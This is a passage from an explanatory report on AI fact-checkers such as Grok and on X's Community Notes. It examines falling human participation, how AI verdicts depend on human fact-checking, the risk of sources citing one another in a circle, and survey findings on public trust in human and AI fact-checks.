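The main evidence that Grok reduced human participation is the shortfall in Community Notes activity that Zhou and Hou measured after its launch. Renault and colleagues also noticed a substantial drop in proposed notes. Indicator reports that they suggest people may be using AI instead, but do not claim to have shown that AI caused the drop.

Grok may not explain all of it. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, ten months before the launch. New authors were also becoming less likely to stay. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025 while the worldwide community shrank. Bobek and colleagues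 found that Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts.

Miller and colleagues explain that X now treats a question like "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a Community Note, and offers such posts to the AI writers. They found that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note, and infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to add another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have looked at the post. On another 30% of posts with a helpful note, no AI had proposed one, so human writers still covered many posts that the AIs missed.

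Losing human writers could do damage quickly, because the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

### What AI verdicts lose if human checking shrinks

AI fact-checkers depend on human work at several points. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that curated evidence can help models that struggle to rate political claims on their own. Li and Bakker's AI note writer often cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. Notes written by people also often rely on professional fact-checkers.

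Suppose human checkers have already dealt with 60% of the false claims that people ask an AI about. If the AI catches 95% of those and half of the others, its hit rate is 77%. If human checkers cover only 30%, the same model's hit rate falls to 63.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a "false" verdict would then raise a 50% suspicion that a claim is false to 86% instead of 89%. The drop in coverage weakens a "true" verdict more, since it would lower the same suspicion to only 29% instead of 20%.

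An audit from before the decline would still show 77%, and new audits would be harder to do, since auditors often take the false claims they test from human fact-checkers. Better models may make up for some of the loss by finding original documents themselves, but somebody still has to interview witnesses or photograph damage.

Sources can also start to rely on one another. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok, and Grok in turn cites Community Notes. If a note repeats a mistake by Grok and Grok later cites the note, a reader will see two sources for a claim that has no evidence behind it. Human raters may catch this, but only if they open the link.

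Martel suggests that AI handle familiar myths and pass breaking news, and anything else it can't verify, to human fact-checkers. This would put human effort where AI is weakest. It requires an AI that can detect when it can't verify something, and someone to pay the fact-checkers.

### Whom the public trusts to check facts

Americans in both parties prefer expert fact-checkers to laypeople, according to a 2025 study by Martel and others that Glauser describes. But participants considered a group of laypeople at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large enough, its members had discussed the question, and it had equal numbers from each political side. A balanced panel of laypeople could therefore mark the easier claims in an audit, and both sides might accept the result.

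People sometimes use a fact-check even when they distrust fact-checkers. In an earlier study with over 14,000 participants, warning labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall and by more than 16% among people who had little trust in fact-checkers.

Researchers know much less about attitudes to AI fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues found in an experiment with 1,592 Americans that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People thus seem to judge some chatbots partly by their political associations, which are a poor substitute for error rates.

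Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok answers "true" when people ask it to check a claim. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, which matches their sample. So people have a fairly good idea of how often Grok confirms a claim, but Wack and Warren didn't ask them how often they think Grok is right.
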